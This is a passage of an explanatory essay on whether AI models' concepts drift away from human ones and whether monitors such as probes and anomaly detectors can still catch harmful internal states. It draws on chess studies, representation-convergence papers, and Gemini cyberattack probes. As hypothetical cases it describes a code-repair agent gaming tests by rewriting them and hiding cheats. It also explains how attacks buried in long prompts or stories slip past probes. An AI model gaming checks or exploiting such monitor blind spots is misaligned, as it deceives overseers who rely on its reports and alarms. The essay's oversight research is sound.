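For one concept, one grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In an early puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen at first. This apparently wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, that weakness makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance the pawn in front of its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural".

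Players have long used bishops to provoke pawn weaknesses, and every part of these plans has a name. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and they say the concepts they found often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play. The new part might be that AlphaZero's network treats these positions as alike. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. If they share a single concept, it is example-only for now, because the only sign that anyone has grasped it is two correct answers.

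She tried to describe the new concepts by relating them to human ones, which she compares to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English translation, through "fun" and "warmth". A regression across thousands of positions linked each new concept to the human concepts that tended to occur with it. The concept with the bishop was most strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. However, 29% of all possible links were significant, so a player can learn very little from a single link.

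This gives some support to a mild form of premise 1. A very strong program seems to draw some distinctions that top players had not, and the players seem able to learn some of them from a handful of examples.

The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already been taught successfully to an earlier version of AlphaZero. The rate of eight successes out of 13 therefore leaves out any concept that no student could learn, and those concepts would worry an overseer most. Because the test used a chess program as the student, it may also have removed some concepts that grandmasters could learn and kept some that they couldn't.

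The five concepts on which nobody improved don't settle the matter either, because each player had only four examples per concept and one hour to study all the examples. Schut adds that the players saw only about a tenth of the concepts her team had found, that the search covered two layers of the network, and that it could detect only concepts stored as directions. To estimate the unlearnable share, researchers would have to try teaching a random sample of the unfiltered candidates. They would also need a way to distinguish concepts that nobody can learn from vectors that are only noise.

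### Human concepts in the layers of another network

AlphaZero might be unusual, and Schut and colleagues looked only near the end of its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program, starting from an earlier point in its network. The program is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested how well probes could detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The positions came from the same collection of strategic puzzles that Schut and colleagues used.

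Lomasov and colleagues tried three kinds of probe. The first adapted Schut and colleagues' concept vectors. The second was logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum and turns it into a probability. The third was a small neural network that read the activations for the whole position. Logistic regression detected the concepts with 70–85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing would score 50% on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. The other two probes showed a broadly similar decline. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network has human-like concepts in its early layers and moves towards "alien representations" in later layers, as it gets closer to choosing a move.

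Human concepts become harder to read in later layers, but the measurements don't show that other concepts replace them. Layers near the output only have to carry information that helps to score a move, so the rest may simply have been dropped. To find alien concepts, Lomasov and colleagues would have had to search for new ones, as Schut and colleagues did, rather than only measure how well human concepts can be read.

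The low scores may also reflect limitations of the probes. The small neural network received all the information that logistic regression did and more, so in principle it could have produced the same answers. Yet on ordinary chess it scored 57–67% in the main comparison, while logistic regression scored 71–82%. The neural network failed to learn from information it had, perhaps because the whole collection contained only 1,500 labelled positions.

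AlphaZero's late layers show no similar collapse. Schut and colleagues' vectors for strategic themes held in 92% of new cases at the end of the main body and 90% in the policy layer. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Lomasov and colleagues', because Schut and colleagues compared good and bad lines from one position rather than positions with and without a concept. Still, human themes were easy to detect close to AlphaZero's output. Premise 2 is also about weaker and stronger models, so even a real decline across the layers of one network would not establish it.

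In their other experiment, Lomasov and colleagues had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are no help. Concept vectors trained on ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on these positions. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%, though an outpost is the same thing in both games. A probe for a familiar concept can therefore become less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

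### Chess has an outside measure of success

Schut and colleagues could score the grandmasters against AlphaZero's moves because they had independent evidence that those moves were good. AlphaZero wins at chess, and the researchers also checked its evaluations by playing positions out, dropping any position where the predicted result changed along the way.

Even in chess, AlphaZero's moves are an imperfect answer key. In one puzzle AlphaZero simplified to a guaranteed draw, and a grandmaster objected that other moves also drew but gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. In another, several moves were about equally good, so a player could miss AlphaZero's choice without misunderstanding anything.

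Most oversight has no such answer key. When an agent rewrites a test and leaves the bug in place, the overseers are trying to judge whether that choice was acceptable, so they cannot use it as the correct answer. A reviewer could study dozens of the agent's decisions and learn to predict them and agree with them more often. By the chess study's standard, that reviewer would have learned the agent's concept, but they may only have learned to approve the same bad choices.

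## Whether models' concepts move away from human ones as they improve

Premise 2 of the weakening argument is that as models improve, more of their behaviour depends on concepts that people lack. The chess researchers studied only one very strong program, so their work doesn't test this trend. To test it, researchers would have to compare both weaker and stronger models with people, and check that the unfamiliar concepts affect what the models do.

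### Why very different minds might share concepts

Some researchers expect the opposite of premise 2. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, is that the world's structure makes certain summaries of it useful to almost anyone, so people and AI systems will both arrive at them. One way to understand the idea is through information at a distance, which Wentworth discusses in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

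Suppose someone rolls a hundred dice behind a screen and pays the players according to the total. A player who knows the total gains nothing from also knowing which die landed on which face. If X is the full list of faces, f(X) is their total and Y is the payout, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

A hundred rolls of a die can produce 6¹⁰⁰ different lists but only 501 different totals, so the total takes far less information to record. A person, a computer and an alien would all benefit from keeping track of it, however differently their minds worked. Similarly, the temperature of the air in a room affects someone standing a metre away, while the speeds of individual molecules hardly matter to them.

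However, the total is special only because the payout depends on nothing else. If the order of the dice also changed the payout slightly, a player with a poor memory would still track only the total, but one with a better memory would earn more by tracking the order too. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much of the world is like the original game, where greater ability gives a player no reason to change concepts.

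### What Wentworth and Yudkowsky expect

In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth looks for the smallest difference in belief that would explain why he is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstraction. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's side perhaps a 10–20% chance of being basically correct. If it is, he thinks AI systems' concepts would "keep getting more alien as their power level ramps up", and looking inside models would yield only weak correlations that fail in new situations. This view is very close to premise 2. If natural abstraction holds, he expects most human concepts to have faithful and not very long translations into a strong AI's internal language.

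The length matters because Wentworth thinks the pessimistic case can hold even if human concepts are translatable. It is enough for the translations to be so long that developers would need extreme precision to get them right. In the earlier terms, human concepts would be unwieldy for the machine.

Wentworth also discusses translating human concepts into the AI's, whereas premise 2 is about concepts that the AI has and people lack. Both could be right, because a model might contain a good version of every human concept alongside a million of its own. A probe for cheating could still work on such a model, because it only needs the human concept to be active when the model cheats. The probe would fail if the model cheated using only concepts that people lack.

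Yudkowsky replied under the post that overlap with human concepts would depend on the kind of concept, a more graded prediction than his line in *AGI Ruin* about an AI whose thoughts are not built from human concepts. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and far less for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind using them. His example is "easy to understand", because whether a proof is easy depends on the reader as well as the proof. An AI with nothing like human effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He counts human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

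On this view, human concepts would fit a model worst where overseers most need them. Someone monitoring the agent that repairs programs needs to know whether it is cheating, which has to do with actions and intentions, and doesn't need to understand its concept of an electron.

Wentworth answered a year and a half later that of course an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally as people do. He thought it could be argued that an AI would still form the concept to predict people, but he was not confident of this. Another reader made the same argument about human values: anything that predicts human behaviour efficiently should represent what people value, because their values help predict what they will do. But Wentworth's point was that an AI could have such a concept and use it very differently from a person.

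A model might represent cheating very well when it reads a story about a dishonest student, yet not use that concept when it chooses its own actions. A probe trained on such stories would then pass every test that used stories but miss the model's own cheating.

Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree less than the post implies. Yudkowsky guessed that more of their disagreement was over whether present training methods can reliably aim an AI at a chosen goal. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed on this, since he doesn't expect those methods to work either.

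Their views still lead to different predictions. Suppose researchers trained probes for physical objects, possible actions, and the model's own states on increasingly capable models, using the same number of labelled examples each time. On Yudkowsky's view, the probes should become less accurate as the models improve, most of all for the model's own states and least for objects, so steady accuracy for all three would count against him. Falling accuracy for ordinary objects would count against Wentworth, because a probe shouldn't need many examples to find a concept with a short translation. Neither result would be decisive, since a probe can read information that a model never uses. One reader of the post also complained that it was unclear what it would mean for the natural abstraction hypothesis to be true or false.

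### Whether models are becoming more alike

There is more evidence on a related question, whether separate models come to resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they do. They think that because pictures and sentences both reflect the same world, networks trained on either will move towards the same statistical model of it as they improve.

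Two networks usually have different numbers of activations, in no common order, so researchers can't simply line them up. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and ran the pictures through an image model and the captions through a language model. For each picture i, let Nₐ(i) be the k other pictures with the most similar activations. Let N_b(i) be the k items whose captions are most similar to caption i in the language model. The score for item i is the share of neighbours on both lists:

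sᵢ = |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

The overall score is the average of sᵢ. Huh and colleagues set k to 10, so if a picture of a lighthouse and its caption have three neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. Unrelated models would score about k/n on average, where n is the number of items, or roughly 0.01 here. Better language models scored higher against image models, even though the language models had been trained only on text, and this finding made the hypothesis well known.

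The scores are low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama and got 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. They also suspected that 1,024 items were too few. In such a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Two models might both put a car next to a lorry only because the collection contains no other vehicle.

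Koepke and colleagues therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. Both are still far above chance, but a score of 0.008 means the models share one neighbour for about every twelve items. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in the image model might now be another car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

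A larger collection makes the test harder for any pair of models, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept their scores as the collection grew, which suggests that the measure alone didn't cause the fall. The score between image and language models also held steady when Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the collection, at one item in every hundred. They conclude that the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Better language models and more detailed captions didn't close the gap. Agreement rose with language-model strength but levelled off among recent models.

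Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own *Umwelt*, or perceptual world. A tick's world is made of heat gradients and a bat's of echoes, and these worlds may overlap only partly.

Another criticism is that size alone can make models look more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways this can happen. One affects measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). These measures start from the covariance between every activation in one model and every activation in the other. If the models are unrelated, each covariance should be zero, but with a limited number of inputs it never is exactly. Squaring the covariances and adding them up gives an expected total of

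d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of activations, each scaled to have a variance of 1 and independent of the rest, and n is the number of inputs. With 1,001 inputs and ten activations in each model, the total is 0.1. With a hundred activations in each, it is 10. CKA divides by a term that also grows with the number of activations, but not as fast, so two unrelated models would score about 0.01 in the first case and about 0.09 in the second. Wider models therefore look more similar even if they have nothing in common. The neighbour score largely escapes this problem, because its chance level depends on k and n but not on the width of the models.

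The other problem is that nobody knows in advance which layers to compare, so researchers often compare every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs. If one of them has 48 layers, there are 576 pairs, and the best score from 576 chance results will tend to be higher than the best from 144.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired pictures with the wrong captions many times, repeated the search for the best layers and recalculated the final score each time, and counted only similarity above what nearly all the shuffled versions reached. Most of the apparent convergence on whole-arrangement measures then disappeared. The networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near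 each other.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that these are separate findings. Gröger and colleagues also used about a thousand items, and in a set that small, an item's ten nearest neighbours reveal only broad categories, so the local agreement that survived may be the same coarse overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues compared a measure of local relations with a measure of distances across the whole collection, so the two measures differ both in scale and in whether they use relations or distances. The paper tests relations and distances separately at both scales and summarises the result in its subtitle as "Structure over Geometry".

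The correction hasn't settled whether models converge across the whole arrangement, either. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues originally had, and found that corrected CKA still rose or fell with language-model size in the same direction as before. It concludes that the question remains open.

These results support a weak form of convergence, in which models trained on different material come to share broad categories. The evidence that they share finer distinctions is poor. Broad categories would be enough for a monitor to tell a discussion of software from a discussion of cooking. But telling an honest repair from a dishonest one requires distinctions within a single category, where Koepke and colleagues found the least agreement.

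### Agreeing with each other is not agreeing with people

Huh and colleagues mainly compare models with one another rather than with people, and two models could converge on concepts that no person has. For example, the networks that learned from Ilyas and colleagues' altered photographs picked up patterns more like one another's than like those any human viewer saw.

Convergence could even be a reason to expect strange concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that human concepts carry some prediction error, and that a system must use different concepts to get far less error. If only a few sets of concepts allow that accuracy, the most capable models would converge on those and all move away from human concepts. In the dice game, every player with a good memory would start tracking the order of the dice. A rising similarity score between models is therefore compatible with both premise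 2 and its opposite.

There is also no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). The paper adds that activations depend on the inputs as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all of the similarity between them. If researchers show two models a thousand pictures that fall into obvious groups, some of the similarity may come from the choice of pictures.

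*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures do not settle what those structures represent. It connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state is active when a model sees a cat or a small dog at dusk. The state might mean "cat" and be wrong about the dogs, or mean "cat or small dog at dusk" and be right every time. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't show which is true, because that model might share either the mistake or the odd concept.

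Brain recordings let researchers compare models with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, argues that if better models approach an accurate picture of the world, and human brains also have one, then models should match brain activity more closely as they grow. Models trained on a wider range of tasks, or on pictures as well as text, should also match better. The review mentions stronger convergence in models that combine several kinds of input, which fits the prediction about pictures and text.

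Even a clear rise in similarity between models' concepts and human ones might not last. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows while machines are catching up with people and widens once they overtake them. If so, similarity would rise at first and later fall. Measurements on models below human level cannot distinguish this pattern from a lasting rise. To do that, researchers would need to compare people with models on tasks where the models are already well ahead, using a measure fine enough to detect differences within a category.

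### Drift inside a single model

Developers face a more immediate version of the problem, because further training changes a model and instruments built for the old version may stop working on the new one. A change in a model's internal concepts is called representational drift. Taylor recommends measuring whether concepts drift during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. He also wants to know whether such training makes it harder to build working probes afterwards.

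Taylor and colleagues make a similar request of developers. They list drift among the properties that need continued measurement, and they want risk assessments to include a forecast of whether each property will last, so that safety arguments don't go out of date unnoticed. UK AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some loss of oversight could go undetected. Measurements could also help settle the experts' disagreement over non-human concepts. The ratings in the AISI study cover only the period before AI systems take over all of AI research and development, so they don't apply to the models far beyond human ability that Wentworth and Yudkowsky are arguing about.

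Measurements of drift can easily go wrong. Suppose the network that represents three colours with two activations is trained further, and all three arrows rotate a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Green moves from (−0.5, 0.87) to (−0.87, −0.5), and red moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The old probe for green still has the weights (−0.5, 0.87) and a threshold of 0.75. It now scores a green patch 0 and a red patch 0.87, so it misses green and flags red.

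The network has lost no information, though. A new probe with the weights (−0.87, −0.5) detects green exactly as well as the old one did. Every patch has the same neighbours at the same distances as before, so the neighbour score and CKA between the old and new versions are both 1. A developer who relied on these similarity scores would see no drift, even though the monitor had failed.

A more useful check would apply the old probe to the new version, then train a fresh probe on the same labelled examples. If the old probe fails and the fresh one works, the concept has moved, and the remedy is to retrain probes after each round of training. It is worrying if the fresh probe does worse than the old one did on the old version, or needs many more examples to do as well. That could happen if rewards led the repair agent to treat honest fixes and undetectable cheats alike, since both earn full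 reward. The agent would then have less use for the human distinction, which would make it harder to find in the activations.

The labelled examples have to include the agent's own behaviour. If they come only from stories about other people's cheating, the fresh probe might do well throughout training while the states behind the agent's own choices changed completely.

### Training on text and training by trial and error

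Language models start with strong pressure to learn human concepts, because they are trained to predict text that people wrote, and people write in terms of the distinctions they draw. A model that can't tell a promise from a prediction, or a joke from an insult, will be bad at predicting what comes next. This pressure exists even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false.

The pressure on models to learn human concepts doesn't stop them from learning others. Predicting text better may require distinctions that no writer has noticed, such as subtle statistical differences between authors. As models improve, more of the remaining gains might come from such distinctions. The similarity studies don't provide direct evidence on this, because they compare how models arrange pictures and captions, not which concepts the models' behaviour depends on.

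Training by trial and error rewards a system for its results, however it reaches them. AlphaZero learned this way and still came to share many concepts with human chess players, but it was trained to win a game that people had long been trying to win too. A system that learned to trade shares in microseconds would have no comparable human experience for its concepts to match.

Developers now commonly train a model on text and then apply reinforcement learning. The model already has human concepts when the second stage begins, and reinforcement learning may leave them mostly unchanged, because a model that can already describe a bug in human terms has an easy way to start fixing it. Longer training gives other concepts more opportunity to replace the human ones. How far this goes depends on the model and the amount of training, so Taylor's proposal to follow concepts through reinforcement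 learning matters more for premise 2 than another comparison between finished models.

Such a study could also test the part of premise 2 about behaviour. Researchers could take a fixed list of human concepts, find the corresponding directions in each saved version of a model, and remove everything else from the activations. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they removed all but five frequencies from their network, which still added correctly. If the model could do less and less with only these directions as training went on, that would support premise 2. The list would leave out many human concepts, so the result for any single version would understate how much people could follow. The change between versions would be more informative, as long as researchers checked that the model had not just switched to human concepts missing from the list.

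## Telling internal states apart without naming them

Premise 3 of the weakening argument is that a monitor can track only what people can describe in human terms. To raise a useful alarm, a monitor has to respond differently to harmful and harmless states, but it is much less clear that anyone has to name the difference, or even understand it.

### What Ashby's law proves about control

A popular version of the law of requisite variety seems to support premise 3. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on control in machines and living things. The popular version says that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs the system. If so, people would have little hope of overseeing a model with far more internal states than they could keep track of.

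Ashby's proof uses a game. One player, D, stands for the disturbances and picks a row of a table. The other, R, is the regulator, who sees the row and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome, and R wants the same outcome every time. Suppose no outcome appears twice in any column. R then has to change column whenever D changes row. With nine rows and three columns, R can hold the outcome steady for three rows at best before running out of new columns, so the nine rows must produce at least three different outcomes. With r rows and c columns, there are at least r/c. Taking logarithms gives

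V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_O, V_D and V_R are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses.

This is a fact about tables, so no invention can change it. It supports the weakest reading of premise 3, which is that if a monitor responds the same way to a harmful state and a harmless one, it will be wrong about one of them.

But R doesn't have to know what the rows stand for. It could just follow a card listing the right column for each row. R may not even need to tell all the rows apart. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests and has only whisky, gin and sherry. Mr A and Mr C both drink sherry, and Mrs B drinks gin. The butler can please any of them with two responses, and only has to distinguish Mrs B from the two men. This works because the sherry column contains the same outcome, a satisfied guest, twice. If an outcome can appear up to k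 times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc).

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the popular version for a similar reason, which is that it ignores variety that disappears without the controller acting. For example, a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

Ashby also argues that size alone doesn't make a system hard to regulate. The main difficulty is usually the variety of the disturbances, which can be smaller than it first appears. A model may have billions of activations, but if all its dangerous states share one detectable pattern, a monitor needs to make only one distinction. We would need experiments to find out whether they do.

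Ashby assumes throughout that somebody has already decided which outcomes are acceptable. An engineer could not work out from the theory of regulation whether a system should stay dry, as a cat must, or wet, as a fish must.

### Observers as groupings of states

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, offers a theory of the distinctions behind the responses counted in Ashby's law. It describes any observer (a person, a program or a model) by which states the observer cannot tell apart. Those states form a group, and every state belongs to exactly one group, an arrangement mathematicians call a partition. Any conclusion the observer draws from what it perceives, including whether to raise an alarm, must be the same for every state in a group.

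Playing cards illustrate how two observers' groupings can relate. Someone who sees only suits can work out whether a card is red or black, so the grouping by suit refines the grouping by colour, meaning that each suit group fits inside one colour group. Someone who sees only ranks is not comparable with someone who sees only suits, because each separates cards that the other merges. Together they can identify every card in the pack. Mahran calls this combined grouping the join, in which two states stay together only if every observer groups them together.

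If a probe gives different results for two states, the model's activations must differ too, but the activations can also differ when the results are the same. For example, the green probe in the colour network from the first section scores 0.5 for both a yellow patch and a green patch at half strength, although their activations are quite different. Identical results prove that the activations are the same only if the probe loses no information about them.

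Mahran shows that adding a monitor to a group lets the group tell more states apart only if the new monitor separates a pair that all the others merge. For example, someone who sees the colours of playing cards adds nothing to someone who sees their suits, because suit already determines colour. An observer also cannot discover its own blind spot by examining merged states one at a time, since it responds to each in the same way. Developers who want to know what a probe misses therefore need another source of information about the cases.

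### Six states and two monitors

Suppose a model has six possible internal states and only s3 leads to harm. A probe sorts the states into two groups, and a monitor that reads the model's text sorts them into three:

| State | Probe | Text monitor | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | A | 1 | No |
| s2 | A | 1 | No |
| s3 | A | 2 | Yes |
| s4 | B | 2 | No |
| s5 | B | 3 | No |
| s6 | B | 3 | No |

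Neither monitor alone isolates s3. An alarm on the probe's group A would also stop s1 and s2, and one on the text monitor's group 2 would also stop s4. The join has four groups, {s1, s2}, {s3}, {s4} and {s5, s6}, so an alarm that needs both A and 2 stops only s3. The monitors together still don't separate s1 from s2 or s5 from s6, but this doesn't matter because those four states are harmless.

The operators can give the harmful state an uninformative label, such as "A2". They don't need to know what the state represents to the model or have a word for it. Ashby's law also allows the monitor to reach the same outcome, a correct decision, in all six states. The monitor has two responses, stop and allow, and each gives the same result for up to five states, so the minimum number of outcomes is 6/(5 × 2) = 0.6, which is less than one.

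The combination works only if someone reads the two monitors together. If separate teams watch the probe and the text, neither will identify s3. The rule for combining the monitors also matters, because an alarm that sounds when either one reports its suspicious group would stop s1, s2 and s4 as well as s3.

A third monitor that groups s1 to s4 together and s5 with s6 would add nothing, because the text monitor already makes that distinction. One that separated s1 from all the others would pass Mahran's test, because it would distinguish two states that neither of the first two monitors tells apart. But it would be useless here, because both of those states are harmless.

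Someone must still know that s3 is the harmful state. With four groups, there are 16 ways to choose which should set off an alarm, and the groupings alone don't show which choice is right. A developer could find the right one by running the model in a closed test environment and recording what happened after each combination.

So premise 3 is false whether "human terms" means a word for the state or an account of what it represents. Someone must still be able to connect the state with harm, but this is a weaker requirement. It is easy to meet when harm is visible soon afterwards, and much harder when people cannot tell, even then, whether a case was harmful. The next section discusses the harder case.

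### Probes in a working product

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Harmful requests can look very similar to harmless security questions, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Security experts labelled the short examples, and the researchers had to decide how bad each kind of mistake was, because a probe could not determine that. When they set each probe's threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2.

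They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested them on prompts that hid an attack among whole libraries of code. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers simply asked to classify each prompt:

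| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of highest single-token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe fails because it averages scores over the whole prompt. If an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 9 each and every other token scores 0, the average over a 900-token prompt is 1, but over 900,000 tokens it is 0.001. The second probe slides a ten-token window along the prompt and keeps the highest weighted average it finds, so the surrounding code can't dilute the attack. The third uses the highest scores of individual tokens, and in a very long harmless prompt a few tokens will nearly always score highly by chance.

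The simplest probe failed because of how it combined its scores. People already had a name for the concept, experts had labelled examples, and the better probes showed that the activations carried the information. Having a name for something is therefore not enough to detect it, and the six states show that it isn't necessary either.

The second probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story. No single method was best on every kind of prompt.

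Two monitors can be combined by having a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. This is less powerful than a full join, because the language model never examines the cases on which the probe is confidently wrong.

These results don't show that probes would work for a machine-only concept, because the experts could recognise an attack when they read one, and so could provide labels and check the answers.

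### When a probe goes quiet

Developers may also use a probe's score in training, for example to stop a model relying on a shortcut. If the probe then detects nothing, they need to know why. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) identifies three possible reasons. The concept may have moved to a different direction in the activations, disappeared from the layer being probed, or taken a form that no weighted sum of the activations can detect.

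They propose five levels of monitoring to tell these apart. The first reuses the old probe. The second fits a new linear probe to the same layer, and the third fits a nonlinear one. The fourth monitors a different layer, and the fifth uses a different model to read the inputs or outputs.

In one experiment, they trained the image model DINOv2 to sort waterbirds from landbirds. Every waterbird in the training pictures was over water and every landbird over land, so the model could sort them by background alone. The researchers then tried to remove information about the background from one layer with LEACE, which makes the average activations for the two backgrounds equal. They measured how often a probe scored a water picture above a land one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe fitted before the removal got 0.44 and one fitted afterwards got 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed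 above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

An example with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose water pictures give either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and land pictures give either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both kinds of picture average (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the activations scores water above land more than half the time. But the product of the two activations is always 1 for water and −1 for land. A later layer can tell them apart by taking the absolute value of the activations' sum, which is 2 for water and 0 for land.

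This is a practical example of Mahran's result. A developer who relied on linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the background, because the probes merged states that later layers could still tell apart.

Fel and colleagues also trained the language model OLMo 3 on pairs of better and worse replies, while penalising any reliance on sycophancy, the habit of giving in when a user objects. The old direction's score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe scored perfectly throughout. The concept had drifted somewhat but still lay mostly along its old direction. In most of the settings they tested, a new linear probe could recover the concept, provided the researchers still had labelled examples to fit it to.

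Some penalties on DINOv2's last layer made even a new nonlinear probe fail. Fel and colleagues interpret this as real erasure, because their probe had more capacity than the part of the model that used that layer. This is probably the closest anyone can get to proving that information is absent, since the model is unlikely to recover what a more powerful probe can't. But the argument depends on training the probe well. In the chess study by Lomasov and colleagues, a neural network probe did worse than a simpler probe whose answers it could in principle have reproduced.

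### Alarms without labels

Probes need labelled examples, and for a machine-only concept there may not be any. An anomaly detector avoids the problem by learning what is ordinary instead of what is harmful. The developer records activations from many runs that seem to be safe, works out the average and usual spread of each activation, and flags new runs that are too far from the average. For two activations that vary independently, the distance d is given by

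d² = (a₁ − m₁)²/σ₁² + (a₂ − m₂)²/σ₂²

where a₁ and a₂ are the new activations, m₁ and m₂ are the averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. If σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is 3, being 3 away from the average adds 9 to the total for the first activation but only 1 for the second, which often varies that much. Real activations are correlated, and a fuller version of the formula allows for that.

This method is the most direct challenge to premise 3 because nobody has to name, describe or label the harmful state. But the detector measures only how rare a state is. In the six-state example, it will flag s5 if s5 is rare, even though s5 is harmless, and it will let s3 through if s3 was common in the runs that seemed safe.

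Because harm is usually rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a service handles a million runs a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector that flags one in a thousand harmless runs and nine of the ten harmful ones will raise about 1,009 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred of them real. Reviewers will also have little information to work with, because they can learn from an anomaly score only that something was unusual, whereas with a probe for cyberattacks they would at least know what to look for.

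A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss any harmful run that was only slightly unusual. Another option is to send the flagged runs to a second monitor. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs it receives and catches 80% of the harmful ones, about 10 false alarms and 7 real ones remain, which a small team could check. This assumes that the two monitors don't make the same mistakes, which a later section discusses. The second monitor also has to distinguish harmful runs from merely unusual ones, so labels are needed again, though for far fewer cases.

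What counts as ordinary also changes as users bring new programming languages and longer documents, and as further training shifts the activations. The probe that flagged 82% of harmless long prompts shows how badly a monitor can perform on input that is merely unfamiliar, although it was not an anomaly detector. Developers would have to keep updating the record of ordinary runs, and each update could include harmful behaviour that nobody had noticed.

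### Separation is a matter of degree

Mahran's groups have sharp boundaries, and the preprint leaves open how well its results extend to observers that separate states only partly, as most real monitors do. Suppose a probe's scores for two states follow bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold is halfway between their averages. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the probe will misclassify 31% of cases. At two standard deviations it will misclassify 16%, and at four about 2%.

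When monitors are noisy, adding another can help even if it draws no new distinction. In the exact theory, two monitors that separate the same pairs of states are no better than one. But if each monitor's average scores for two states differ by one standard deviation, and the monitors' errors are unrelated, averaging the scores of two monitors widens the gap to about 1.4 standard deviations. This cuts the error rate from 31% to 24%. Averaging four would cut it to 16%.

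Noise also weakens the solution to the six-state example. If each monitor puts a state in the wrong group 10% of the time, independently of the other, both will be right about s3 only 81% of the time. The combined alarm would then miss 19% of harmful cases, about twice as many as either monitor would miss alone.

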